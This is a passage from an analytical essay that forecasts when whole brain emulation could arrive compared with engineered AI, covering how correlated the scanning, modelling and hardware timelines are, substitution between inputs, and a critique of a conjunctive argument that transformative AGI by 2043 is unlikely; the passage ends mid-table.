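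Sandberg's model has something similar. He assumed that researchers would at some point move from small exploratory scans to industrial work on whole brains, and he started the clocks for scanning and neuroscience in that same year. The correlation this creates follows from the variances (the squares of the standard deviations). A start date that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 30-year period has a variance of 30²/12, or 75. The time that scanning takes adds about 64, and the time that neuroscience takes adds up to 900:

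r = 75 / √((75 + 64) × (75 + 900)) ≈ 0.20

If negative neuroscience times are made positive, as negative scanning times are in the model, the 900 shrinks and r rises to about 0.3. So although Sandberg describes his dates as partially dependent, the dependence is weak. Hardware shares no cause with scanning or neuroscience.

Funders of a small field also have to divide a limited budget. If they spend more on microscopes, they have less for recording neurons, so faster scanning may mean slower modelling. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), a report by the technology nonprofit that also ran the Berkeley meeting, describes a very small example. Participants voted to give the largest development grant, $3,000, to a comparison of scanning methods, and the next largest, $2,000, to a plan for emulating the simplest possible set of neurons. Uncertainty about the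 total budget makes the completion dates for scanning and modelling more correlated, while uncertainty about how funders will divide it makes them less correlated.

Money also helps scanning more than modelling, and computing power depends very little on emulation funding.

### AI tools

Better AI already helps with all three requirements. The largest computing clusters were built to meet demand for AI, and AI software such as PATHFINDER now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand. AI also helps modellers fit their parameters.

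Modellers used to adjust a few parameters by hand until the model neuron's voltage looked about right. In 2007, Druckmann and colleagues introduced a method based on genetic algorithms, which generate many sets of parameters, keep the sets that best reproduce the recordings, and vary them to produce the next generation. Some recent simulators use the method that trains artificial neural networks. They calculate how the mismatch with the recording would change if each parameter rose slightly, then adjust all the parameters together to reduce the mismatch. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this works for Hodgkin–Huxley equations because they are usually smooth. A simple model neuron that resets abruptly after each spike is harder to fit this way.

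Some speakers at the 2023 workshop expected a great deal from AI. According to the Foresight Institute, David Dalrymple of Oxford University proposed using it to fill in parameters from images of dead tissue. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain by 2028. He thought scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Schons's 2026 estimate for the first human connectome is about a thousand times higher, and nobody has yet mapped even a mouse brain. At the workshop, Niccolò Zanichelli called machine learning a foundational technology for connectomics but doubted that wiring maps or recordings would be enough to reconstruct a human brain in detail.

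Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he is sceptical that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with "dozens of sequential dependencies and failure modes". Suppose a project spends half its time on tracing and fitting, and half on preparing and imaging tissue. If AI makes tracing and fitting ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, and even infinitely fast software would only halve the time.

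The slow steps are mostly physical. Tissue has to react with chemicals, and laboratory staff learn much of the craft through years of practice. Plasticity experiments have similar limits. According to the 2026 memo on AI strategy, neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can use them.

Better AI would therefore bring all three dates forward, but by different amounts, and the laboratory steps could still run late for unrelated reasons, so AI is a source of moderate correlation. Better AI would also speed up the development of engineered AI, so it affects which arrives first as well as when emulation arrives.

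### Feedback between scanning and modelling

Sandberg suggested that a better version of his model might include feedback, because good scanning methods are likely to speed up neuroscience and vice versa. Scans give modellers the wiring and sometimes other data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues that combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy. The study found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so a scan can supply a value that modellers would otherwise have to measure in living tissue.

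Models also help scanning by showing what a scan should record. The fruit fly feeding model failed on a neuron that seems to signal through neuropeptides, which suggests that future scans should label neuropeptides.

Research on small animals gives mixed evidence on how strong this feedback is. Shiu and colleagues published their fruit fly model in 2024, the same year as the full wiring diagram of a female fly's brain. But the worm C. elegans, which was scanned much earlier, still has no faithful emulation, so an early scan doesn't guarantee an early model.

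Correlation can also arise because one team has to wait for another. Suppose modellers can't finish until they have a complete scan, and always need another ten years after that. Modelling is then always last, so there is no conjunction delay, and the two dates are perfectly correlated. But emulation is more vulnerable to a late scan, because a ten-year delay in scanning postpones it by the full ten years, compared with about four in the two-requirement example with independent dates.

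### The case for independence

The 2026 memo divides emulation into two "largely independent" technical challenges, scanning and working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. This division has some merit, because the two kinds of work need different instruments and skills and can fail for different reasons. Progress on one also doesn't necessarily help with the other. A faster microscope, for example, doesn't reveal how synapses change over a week. The forty-year gap between scanning and modelling in the worm also fits this view, though it is only one case.

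However, separate tasks can have correlated completion dates. Two flights from the same airport are separate, but a storm can delay both. The memo mentions one link between scanning and modelling: if neuron models need more parameters, the scan must collect more information. The memo's wording supports treating the two as distinct problems but isn't evidence that r is zero.

Computing power is close to independent for another reason. If a moderately detailed emulation is enough, computers can already do the arithmetic, so there is no uncertain date to correlate with the other requirements. Data movement is still a problem, but probably not the last one to be solved. In most scenarios, therefore, only the correlation between scanning and modelling matters. If emulation needs molecular detail, however, all three requirements would be met late.

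The suggested range of 0.2 to 0.5 starts from the weak correlation in Sandberg's model. AI tools, feedback, and shared uncertainty about the level of detail raise the estimate. Competition for money lowers it, as does the possibility that finer models need less theory. A value near 0 or 1 would require strong evidence.

### How much correlation shortens the delay

Suppose again that each requirement has a 50% chance of being ready by some year. If the dates are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them), the chance that two particular requirements are both ready is:

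P₂ = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

The formula for three follows by counting. The chance that at least one is ready equals the three single chances, minus the three chances for pairs, plus the chance P₃ that all are ready. It also equals 1 − P₃, because at 50% each, having none ready is exactly as likely as having all three. So:

1 − P₃ = 3/2 − 3P₂ + P₃

P₃ = 1/8 + (3/4π) arcsin(r)

With no correlation, the chance that all three requirements are ready is 12.5%, as before. It rises to 25% at r = 0.5 and about 35% at r = 0.8. It can't exceed 50%, the chance that any given one is ready.

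If the requirements have the same average date and the same standard deviation s, a correlation of r between their dates multiplies the conjunction delay by √(1 − r). Each date is the sum of a shared part and a private part. The shared part has variance rs² and moves all the dates together, so only the private parts, with standard deviation s√(1 − r), can make one date later than another. Three such requirements therefore have a delay of 0.85s√(1 − r).

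In the two-requirement example, where modelling arrives in 2055 on average and scanning in 2045, Clark's formula still works. Correlation changes only the value of a, which becomes:

a = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

At r = 0.5, a falls from 18.0 to 13.2 years and the conjunction delay falls from 3.3 to 1.7 years. The table compares other values, and its middle column uses a standard deviation of 15 years for each requirement.

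| Correlation | Chance that all three are ready, at 50% each | Delay with three equal requirements, in years | Delay in the two-requirement example, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | Under 0.1 |

A negative correlation has the opposite effect. At r = −0.3, the delay in the two-requirement example rises to 4.1 years.

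In that example, a correlation of 0.5 brings emulation forward by about a year and a half on average. It raises the chance of emulation by 2045 from 13% to 19%, and by 2055 from 42% to 47%. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about the date for modelling, which has a standard deviation of 15 years.

Correlation matters more for the chance of a very early arrival than for the average arrival date. With three equal requirements, emulation arrives at least 15 years before their shared average date only if all three are met that early. The chance of this is 0.4% if they are independent and about 3.4% if r is 0.5. Forecasters who assume independence could therefore be nearly right about emulation's average arrival date but badly underestimate the chance that it arrives very early.

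Perfect correlation could remove the conjunction delay, but emulation would still have to wait for its slowest requirement. In the example, that is modelling, which arrives in 2055 on average, so emulation would too. Researchers could bring that average date forward only by finishing modelling sooner or finding a way to need less of it.

### Substituting one requirement for another

Substitution means using more of one requirement so that emulation needs less of another. Unlike correlation, it can keep a late requirement from delaying a project. Under the maximum rule, excellent scanning doesn't help a project that lacks good neuron models, but with substitution, a more detailed scan might make up for some of what the modellers don't know.

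One proposal is to replace recordings of living neurons with molecular labels. Schons expects that for large brains, researchers will increasingly infer activity from structural and molecular data, which they can collect from dead tissue. He calls the approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data is needed to emulate mammal brains. The link between synapse size and strength is evidence that some of these inferences will work.

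Evidence from the worm is less encouraging. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Barry Bentley said that a synapse connects only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. That figure probably overstates the problem, because two neurons can be active together if a third drives both, or if signals pass between them through several other cells. But Bentley also cited molecular studies showing that many of the worm's chemical signals act on cells with no synapse from the sender. A scan would have to label those chemicals and their receptors, and modellers would need to know how far the chemicals spread. Even with those labels, modellers would still need experiments on living cells to learn the plasticity rules.

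Another proposal is to use extra computing power in place of understanding. Modellers could simulate a synapse's molecules instead of discovering a simple rule for how it changes. This takes a great deal of computing. The 2026 memo cites a simulation of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse), in which ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 processor-core hours. Synaptic changes unfold over minutes to hours and involve many pathways. The memo roughly estimates that, with current algorithms, each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory one, though it would also yield more information.

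Modellers could also skip the biology and train a large neural network on recordings, but even for the worm, highly predictive models would need far more recordings than now exist. Complete recordings of mammalian brains are out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models of large brains will still need assumptions from biology to narrow down the possible parameters. Recovering the wiring of a particular brain also requires scanning it, however much computing power is available.

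Low-fidelity emulation would lower every requirement at once. Rao uses "hi-fi" for a digital brain based fully or almost fully on biological models, and "lo-fi" for whole-brain models based on partial data, animal models or other technology. Three of the lo-fi proposals at the 2024 workshop rely on the methods behind large language models:

- Catalin Mitelut of New York University plans to record rodents' neurons and behaviour as they move around freely, and to train a model that predicts both. He asks whether this could achieve emulation without extensive research into the mechanisms.
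- Aurelia Song of Nectome described one model trained only on fMRI scans, which track blood oxygen in living brains, and another based on connectomes. She thought that combining them might work best.
- Patrick Mineault estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings exist, comparable to a trillion tokens (the fragments of text on which language models train). He thought this might be close to enough, although researchers would have to make data from different animals comparable.

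A model trained only on fMRI would need no synaptic scan and no theory of how neurons work, and the scanners already exist. But fMRI is so coarse that many different brains could produce nearly the same data. Like the language model trained on a diary, the fMRI model would have to invent any memory that its data didn't reveal.

By the definition used here, such a model is a simulation, not an emulation. Mitelut's proposal has the same problem unless the trained model happens to recover the brain's own mechanisms, and predicting behaviour well wouldn't prove that it had. A low-fidelity model that could do most human jobs would be an important technology and could be built before there is a complete connectome, but it would be more like an AI system trained on brain data than a copy of a brain.

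## Whether engineered AI can advance on a single front

The conjunctive argument's premise about engineered AI, that it can progress on one front while others stand still, could mean three things:

- One input alone, taken far enough, would produce transformative AI.
- Improving one input produces better systems even if nobody improves the others.
- Many different designs could reach transformative AI, so the failure of some wouldn't matter.

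The claim that engineered AI can advance on a single front is false if it means that AI needs only one input, because every AI system so far has needed more than one. A weaker reading is that improving one input produces better systems, which recent language models partly support. The claim can also mean that there are alternative designs for AI, but each would have its own requirements.

### What engineered AI requires

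An AI system needs chips to train and run it, algorithms, data, and money. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, groups these into hardware and "AI research", and writes that together they "seem necessary and sufficient" for engineered AI if they are advanced enough. If both are necessary, engineered AI, like brain emulation, needs more than one thing at once.

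Eth lists three requirements for emulation: hardware, neuroscience, and tiny probes that can record inside a living brain. The list for AI is shorter, with only hardware and AI research, but that doesn't make AI easier, because "AI research" covers nearly everything except the chips. Eth also notes that hardware and AI research speed each other up. Faster computers let researchers test more algorithms, and better algorithms help engineers design chips. The dates when the two will be ready are therefore positively correlated, which shortens AI's own conjunction delay.

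Bostrom's seed AI, which somebody might in principle have written on a personal computer in 2014, comes closest to an AI that waits for a single input. It would still need a computer, but a requirement that everyone has already met can't delay anything. Actual AI development has needed much more of every input. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast the inputs have grown:

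| Input | Estimated growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train notable models | 4–5 times, since 2010 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2–3 times, 2023–2025 |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 1.5–10 times, depending on the method |
| AI company revenue | About 3 times |
| Data | Hardly any estimates |

Of the inputs to AI progress, data's contribution is the least certain. Some researchers think that most of the apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data, while others think that better algorithms mainly let developers get more out of the data they have. Because all the inputs grew together, the historical record doesn't show how far AI would have got if only one had grown.

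### The earliest of several routes

If several designs could work, AI arrives when the first of them has everything it needs. For routes that each need hardware, algorithms and data:

T_route = max(T_hardware, T_algorithms, T_data)

T_AI = min(T_route 1, T_route 2, …)

Each route has the same kind of conjunction delay as emulation, but having several routes makes AI likely to arrive earlier. Suppose every input has the same average date, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and all the dates are independent. A single route then arrives 12.7 years after that average date, as emulation would with three equal requirements. The table shows how adding routes changes this delay, first if the routes have nothing in common and then if they all depend on the same hardware.

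| Number of routes | Chance of AI when each input is 50% likely to be ready | Same, with shared hardware | Average delay in years | Same, with shared hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 23% | 22% | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 41% | 34% | 1.4 | 5.0 |

With four separate routes, AI avoids almost all of the delay. If the routes share hardware, the chance can never exceed 50%, however many there are, because none can work without it. Real AI projects also compete for the same money and train on much of the same data, so the columns for shared hardware are closer to the truth, though probably still too favourable to AI.

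The number of promising routes is also unclear. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Müller and Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. Nobody in a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI authors chose brain emulation, but 46% of participants at conferences on general AI did.

### Better algorithms in place of computing power

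OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its final training run probably used less computing power than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5 still did better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and in post-training, developers refine its behaviour, for example by rewarding correct solutions. Until recently, most models had 100 times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to post-train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that developers could then cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $22 million of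 training achieves the same performance that used to cost $202 million.

But OpenAI's other inputs grew too. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So developing GPT-5 probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments used most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Taking post-training further would have required still more experiments, and data that OpenAI didn't have. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that better methods can replace computing power in a training run, but weak evidence that anyone could have found those methods without more computing power.

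### Algorithms that work better at large scale

Some algorithms also need a lot of computing power before they help much. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined that estimate by removing innovations from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for others, such as improved datasets, raised the total to about 76 times.

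The team then compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The largest test models had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. Transformers needed about an eighth as much computing as LSTMs to reach an easy performance target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold. The team estimates that all the innovations together give a 3,360-fold advantage at that scale, with a factor of 1,309 coming from innovations that help more at larger scale and a factor of 2.6 from the rest.

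A developer who had kept to a small computing budget would therefore have gained less than a hundredfold from the innovations that gave large developers a gain of thousands of times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same difference in terms of capability. If algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, they add the same amount of capability at any budget, but if they do, they can add much more at larger budgets.

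The figure of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured trend would change it considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for this kind of scale dependence, by fitting statistical models to historical systems, and found it negligible. The experiments seem to be better evidence, because in the historical systems computing budgets grew as algorithms improved, which makes their effects hard to separate.

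Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how scale dependence could stop progress. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, T the computing power used for training, and C the capability of the resulting system:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Beyond that point, better algorithms wouldn't improve the systems until somebody bought more chips.

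### Measuring how far inputs replace each other

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. For research computing K and research labour L, a standard formula for effective research effort is:

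F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to computing. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and a company multiplies its research labour by 100 without buying more computing. At σ = 2, research effort rises about 30 times. At σ = 0.5, it only doubles, and no amount of extra labour would raise it further. At σ = 0, it doesn't rise at all.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. Using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they tested how computing per employee changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave σ = 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. Their second model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest AI models,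 so experiments get more expensive as those models grow. It gave σ = −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many wages from job adverts and similar sources, and they assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ. But if the ratio changed over the years, both estimates of σ could be wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They also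 report that their results held up in alternative versions of the analysis, although a different way of calculating computing prices cut the first estimate to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. In other models, the answer to a similar question is an assumption. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements and mentions computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck.

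Cunningham and colleagues also apply a demanding test of progress on one front: whether AI could keep accelerating its own development while computing power and human labour stayed fixed. By their rough estimate, it would do so if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, and the team thinks the fourfold figure is too high. Below the threshold, better algorithms would still bring progress, but progress would slow unless other inputs kept growing. The productivity gain per point seems to be rising, though, so AI could pass the threshold later.

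The evidence supports a limited version of the single-front claim. Improving one input gives better systems for a while, but the gains probably shrink if the other inputs don't also improve.

### A conjunctive argument against AI itself

If AI also has several requirements, multiplying their probabilities can make it look improbable too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made this calculation in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between 10% and 45%. To count as transformative, AI had to perform nearly all valuable human tasks for $25 an hour or less and already be working at large scale by 2043. They listed ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column below adds a comparison with emulation.

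| Step | Probability | Would emulation need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | No, but it needs scanning and modelling |
| Find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Mostly not, because a copied expert already has the skills |
| Bring running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Yes |
| Invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Yes |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | Yes |
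| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | Yes |
| Avoid delay caused by AI itself, such as warnings to slow down | 90% | Probably |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | Yes |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | Yes |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Yes |

The product of the steps' probabilities is 0.4%, and the hardest step is lowering the running cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need a number within a factor of 10,000 of that. They thought current hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years.

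They admit that multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low answer, and they reply to two of the complaints Yudkowsky makes in describing the multiple-stage fallacy. On parallel routes, they say their steps are generic and don't assume particular algorithms, and the only firm technical assumption they acknowledge is that AGI will run on semiconductor transistors. On conditional probabilities, they say many of their estimates would be quite different if they weren't conditioned on the earlier steps. For example, they expect a world close to transformative AGI to build chip factories much faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war and regulation.

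The reply about parallel routes works better for hardware than for learning. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues that AI would have to learn faster than humans because many skills take people years of practice. But a machine that had learned a job slowly could be copied as often as needed, so the slow training would have to happen only once. That training could still miss a 2043 deadline if it started late.

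Their evidence on algorithms is also uneven. They cite the failure to emulate the worm *C. elegans* as a sign that "something's missing on the algorithm side". But modellers also lack biological measurements that engineered AI doesn't need, such as how the worm's chemical signals act. Their long table of failed predictions about self-driving cars is more relevant, since it shows how often people mistake a promising demonstration for a reliable product.

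The low result depends heavily on a definition that requires AI to be cheap and widespread as well as capable. Which technology arrives first depends only on capability, and dropping the steps for cost and mass production raises the combined probability from 0.4% to 5%. Dropping robots as well raises it to 9%. The full list also gives emulation little advantage over AI, because most of the steps apply to both. Emulation would probably do worse on cost, since an hour of an emulated person's work would cost thousands of dollars on the estimates given earlier.

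### What progress by late 2026 changes

Progress since 2023 matters most for the software steps. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared the research decisions of AI models and human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. In company tests, leading models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, although the models still often fail at complex debugging. The companies were testing their own models, on tasks that are easier to check than most jobs. Still, the results make the 60% estimate for inventing the algorithms seem low. Learning quickly in unfamiliar settings remains more doubtful, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI researchers could plausibly improve benchmark scores without achieving that kind of breakthrough.

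The evidence on running costs is mixed. Computing is quickly getting cheaper, but reasoning models use more of it for each answer, so some of the money saved on training is spent on running them instead. The step for chips and power looks more achievable than it did in 2023, because global AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months. However, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, which fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's prediction that more capable AI would provoke more resistance. Improvements in language models are weak evidence about the odds for robots, wars, pandemics or depressions.

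If someone now gives both software steps 90% and the chip step 80%, the product rises only to 2.3%. To reach 10%, the cost step would also have to rise from 16% to about 68%. But after dropping the steps for cost, robots and mass production of chips, 90% for each software step gives 31%. Software progress therefore matters far more to which technology arrives first than to the question the paper asked.

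### Starting from systems that work

AI developers have already met the minimum for every input a useful system needs, so they can add a little more computing power, data or research effort to a working system and measure whether it improves. Partial progress also earns money, which is a separate reason for AI to advance faster.

A working AI system can still lack something essential. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI whose overall efficiency A depends on two algorithms, with 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second algorithm a hundred times better raises A only to 0.99, and improving it further cannot raise A above 1. AI progress could be limited in this way by a requirement that is slow to improve and that nobody has yet identified, perhaps the ability to learn efficiently on the job.

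Emulation gives researchers much less to build on. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares it to stealing advanced technology from behind a lock, where better lockpicks bring no visible benefit until one opens the door. The comparison goes a little too far, because researchers can emulate small animals first and learn from the results. But even a perfect fly emulation couldn't do part of a human's job, whereas today's language models already can. Nobody has yet built even a poorly working human emulation that a better scanner or a faster computer could improve.

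## What shared causes do to the order of arrival

Correlation among emulation's own requirements makes an early emulation more likely, because scanning and modelling then tend to be early together. Correlation between emulation and engineered AI, however, makes it harder for emulation to arrive first, because most current forecasts put AI ahead and causes that move both dates equally don't change the order. If a shared cause brings both technologies forward by five years, for example, the gap between them stays the same.

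Few shared causes move the arrival dates of emulation and AI equally. Anyone who wants emulation to come first has to find inputs that help it more than they help AI. Participants in the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop explored this by assessing which approaches to emulation a coordinated effort could speed up.

### Following each input to both technologies

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon named three inputs to emulation: hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She thought that hardware was difficult to influence and that engineers could automate much of the imaging. Computational neuroscience seemed to her the most likely bottleneck, and she thought extra funding might ease it. But all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, and she left open which technology would gain more.

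Eth compares the inputs to emulation, brain-like AI and AI designed from scratch. Computing hardware is the only major input that all three need directly, and emulation presumably needs the most of it. Brain-like AI and emulation both need neuroscience, but designers of brain-like AI need to understand the brain's general principles, while emulation teams need to know its details.

| Input | Effect on emulation | Effect on AI designed from scratch | Effect on brain-like AI |
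|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Small, if moderate detail is enough | Large | Large |
| AI research tools | Large for tracing and fitting, small for laboratory work | Large | Large |
| Brain imaging | Essential | Almost none | Some |
| Computational neuroscience | Essential | Little so far | Essential |

Better chips help AI more than emulation. AI companies use every improvement to train and run larger systems, whereas emulation at the level of neurons and synapses is limited mainly by a lack of scans and models. AI tools also help AI more, because they speed up work on computers more than the laboratory work that emulation needs.

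Brain imaging is the exception, since faster microscopes help emulation a great deal and language models almost not at all. Someone trying to change the order of arrival would therefore do better to fund microscopes than chips. But scanning is probably not the slowest requirement, so finishing it sooner would bring emulation forward only slightly.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the arrival dates of AI and brain emulation. It is probably positive, mostly because AI tools would help emulation research, and probably below 0.5, because emulation's slow laboratory work has little to do with AI.

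### Brain-like AI as a by-product

An emulation needs all of the brain's important mechanisms, but an AI developer can use even one. Suppose modellers discovered the rule by which synapses in the cortex change as a person learns. They still couldn't emulate anybody without a scan, but an AI company could try the rule in its own networks immediately. AISafety.info concludes that emulation is unlikely to arrive before brain-like AGI, because modelling the brain's components will probably make it easier to design an AGI than to copy a brain exactly.

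How much emulation research helps AI developers depends on which requirement researchers meet first. A connectome without neuron models is of limited use to them, since it mostly records how one brain is connected. Plasticity rules could be much more useful, because they might work in a network of any design. In the two-requirement example, where modelling is ready in 2055 on average and scanning in 2045, modelling is ready first in 29% of cases. In those cases, AI developers would have an average of 11 years to use what the modellers had learned before scanning was ready.

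Emulation teams may also end up building brain-like AI themselves if they train artificial networks to stand in for the parts of neurons they can't measure.

The main reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. According to *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, a 2024 article in *Biological Cybernetics*, the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. The 2026 memo on AI strategy gives the example of temporal-difference learning, a way for programs to learn to predict rewards. Richard Sutton developed it from behavioural psychology and mathematics, and neuroscientists found a matching pattern in dopamine neurons nearly a decade later.

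The memo estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress, with zero as the single most likely value. On that estimate, spending $100 million on emulation research would make advanced AI arrive about a day earlier.

Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, were more hopeful. They called neuroscience a rich source of ideas for new algorithms and pointed out that the brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible. But developers have since made most of their progress without neuroscience, through better training methods, more data and more computing power, so the sceptics have the better case about the recent past.

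Their evidence is weaker for a future in which emulation is close, because no AI developer has ever had a full account of how a brain learns. The memo allows for such a surprise. If each decade brings a 20% chance of a neuroscience discovery that advances AI by five years, the expected gain is one year per decade.

Eth proposed developing tiny brain probes, which he lists among emulation's requirements, to help emulation more than brain-like AI. Designers of brain-like AI might manage without them. The probes would also help brain-like AI catch up with AI designed from scratch, which he considered a danger. But he expected emulation and brain-like AI to arrive close together, which makes a small push more likely to change which comes first.

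Suppose, for illustration, that the gap between two technologies' arrival dates has a standard deviation of 15 years. If one technology is two years behind on average, bringing it forward by three years raises its chance of arriving first by 8 percentage points. If it is 20 years behind, the same change adds only 4 points. Eth's proposal therefore makes sense if AI designed from scratch is a long way off. If such AI arrives in the 2030s, the probes would mostly affect which of the brain-based technologies comes second.

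### Calculating the chance that emulation comes first

Suppose emulation arrives in 2058 on average with a standard deviation of 15 years, and engineered AI arrives in 2035 on average with a standard deviation of 10. The emulation date comes from the two-requirement example and the AI date is invented. If the dates are jointly normal, the chance that emulation comes first is:

P(emulation first) = Φ((μ_AI − μ_E) / √(σ_E² + σ_AI² − 2rσ_Eσ_AI))

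The notation follows Clark's formula, except that r is now the correlation between the dates for emulation and AI. With r = 0, the square root is 18.0 years. Emulation is on average 23 years behind, or 1.28 standard deviations, so its chance of being first is 10%. At r = 0.5, the square root falls to 13.2 years and the chance to 4%, because the average gap is still 23 years but there is less independent variation in the two dates that could close it.

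| Emulation's average date | AI's average date | Chance emulation is first, r = 0 | Chance emulation is first, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2058 | 2035 | 10% | 4% |
| 2055, with no conjunction delay | 2035 | 13% | 7% |
| 2052, with modelling ten years faster | 2035 | 17% | 10% |
| 2058 | 2050 | 33% | 27% |

The second row shows how much the conjunction matters. If emulation needed only modelling, its slowest requirement, it would arrive in 2055 on average and have a 13% chance of being first. Two technologies with the same average date would each have a 50% chance, so the 20-year gap between modelling and AI lowers emulation's chance by about 37 percentage points. Needing a scan as well lowers it by about 3 more.

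That calculation somewhat overstates emulation's chances, because it treats emulation's date as a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years. To beat an AI that arrives around 2035, emulation needs both scanning and modelling to be unusually early, which is less likely than the single curve implies. Treating the two dates as separate and independent lowers emulation's chance of arriving first from 10% to 6%. Needing both then reduces that chance by about 7 percentage points, roughly half of the 13% it would otherwise be. The reduction would be smaller if the scanning and modelling dates were correlated.

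The bell curves also include some dates that have already passed, but leaving out cases in which either technology arrived before 2026 raises the 10% figure only to about 11%. The date for AI matters far more, since moving it from 2035 to 2050 more than triples emulation's chance of arriving first.

### If AI builds the emulation

AI could also cause emulation directly. Salamon mentioned that people might use a partly controlled AGI to develop emulation, then use the emulations to help build more advanced AI.

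The 2026 memo estimates how long this would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and removed every obstacle except the physical work:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
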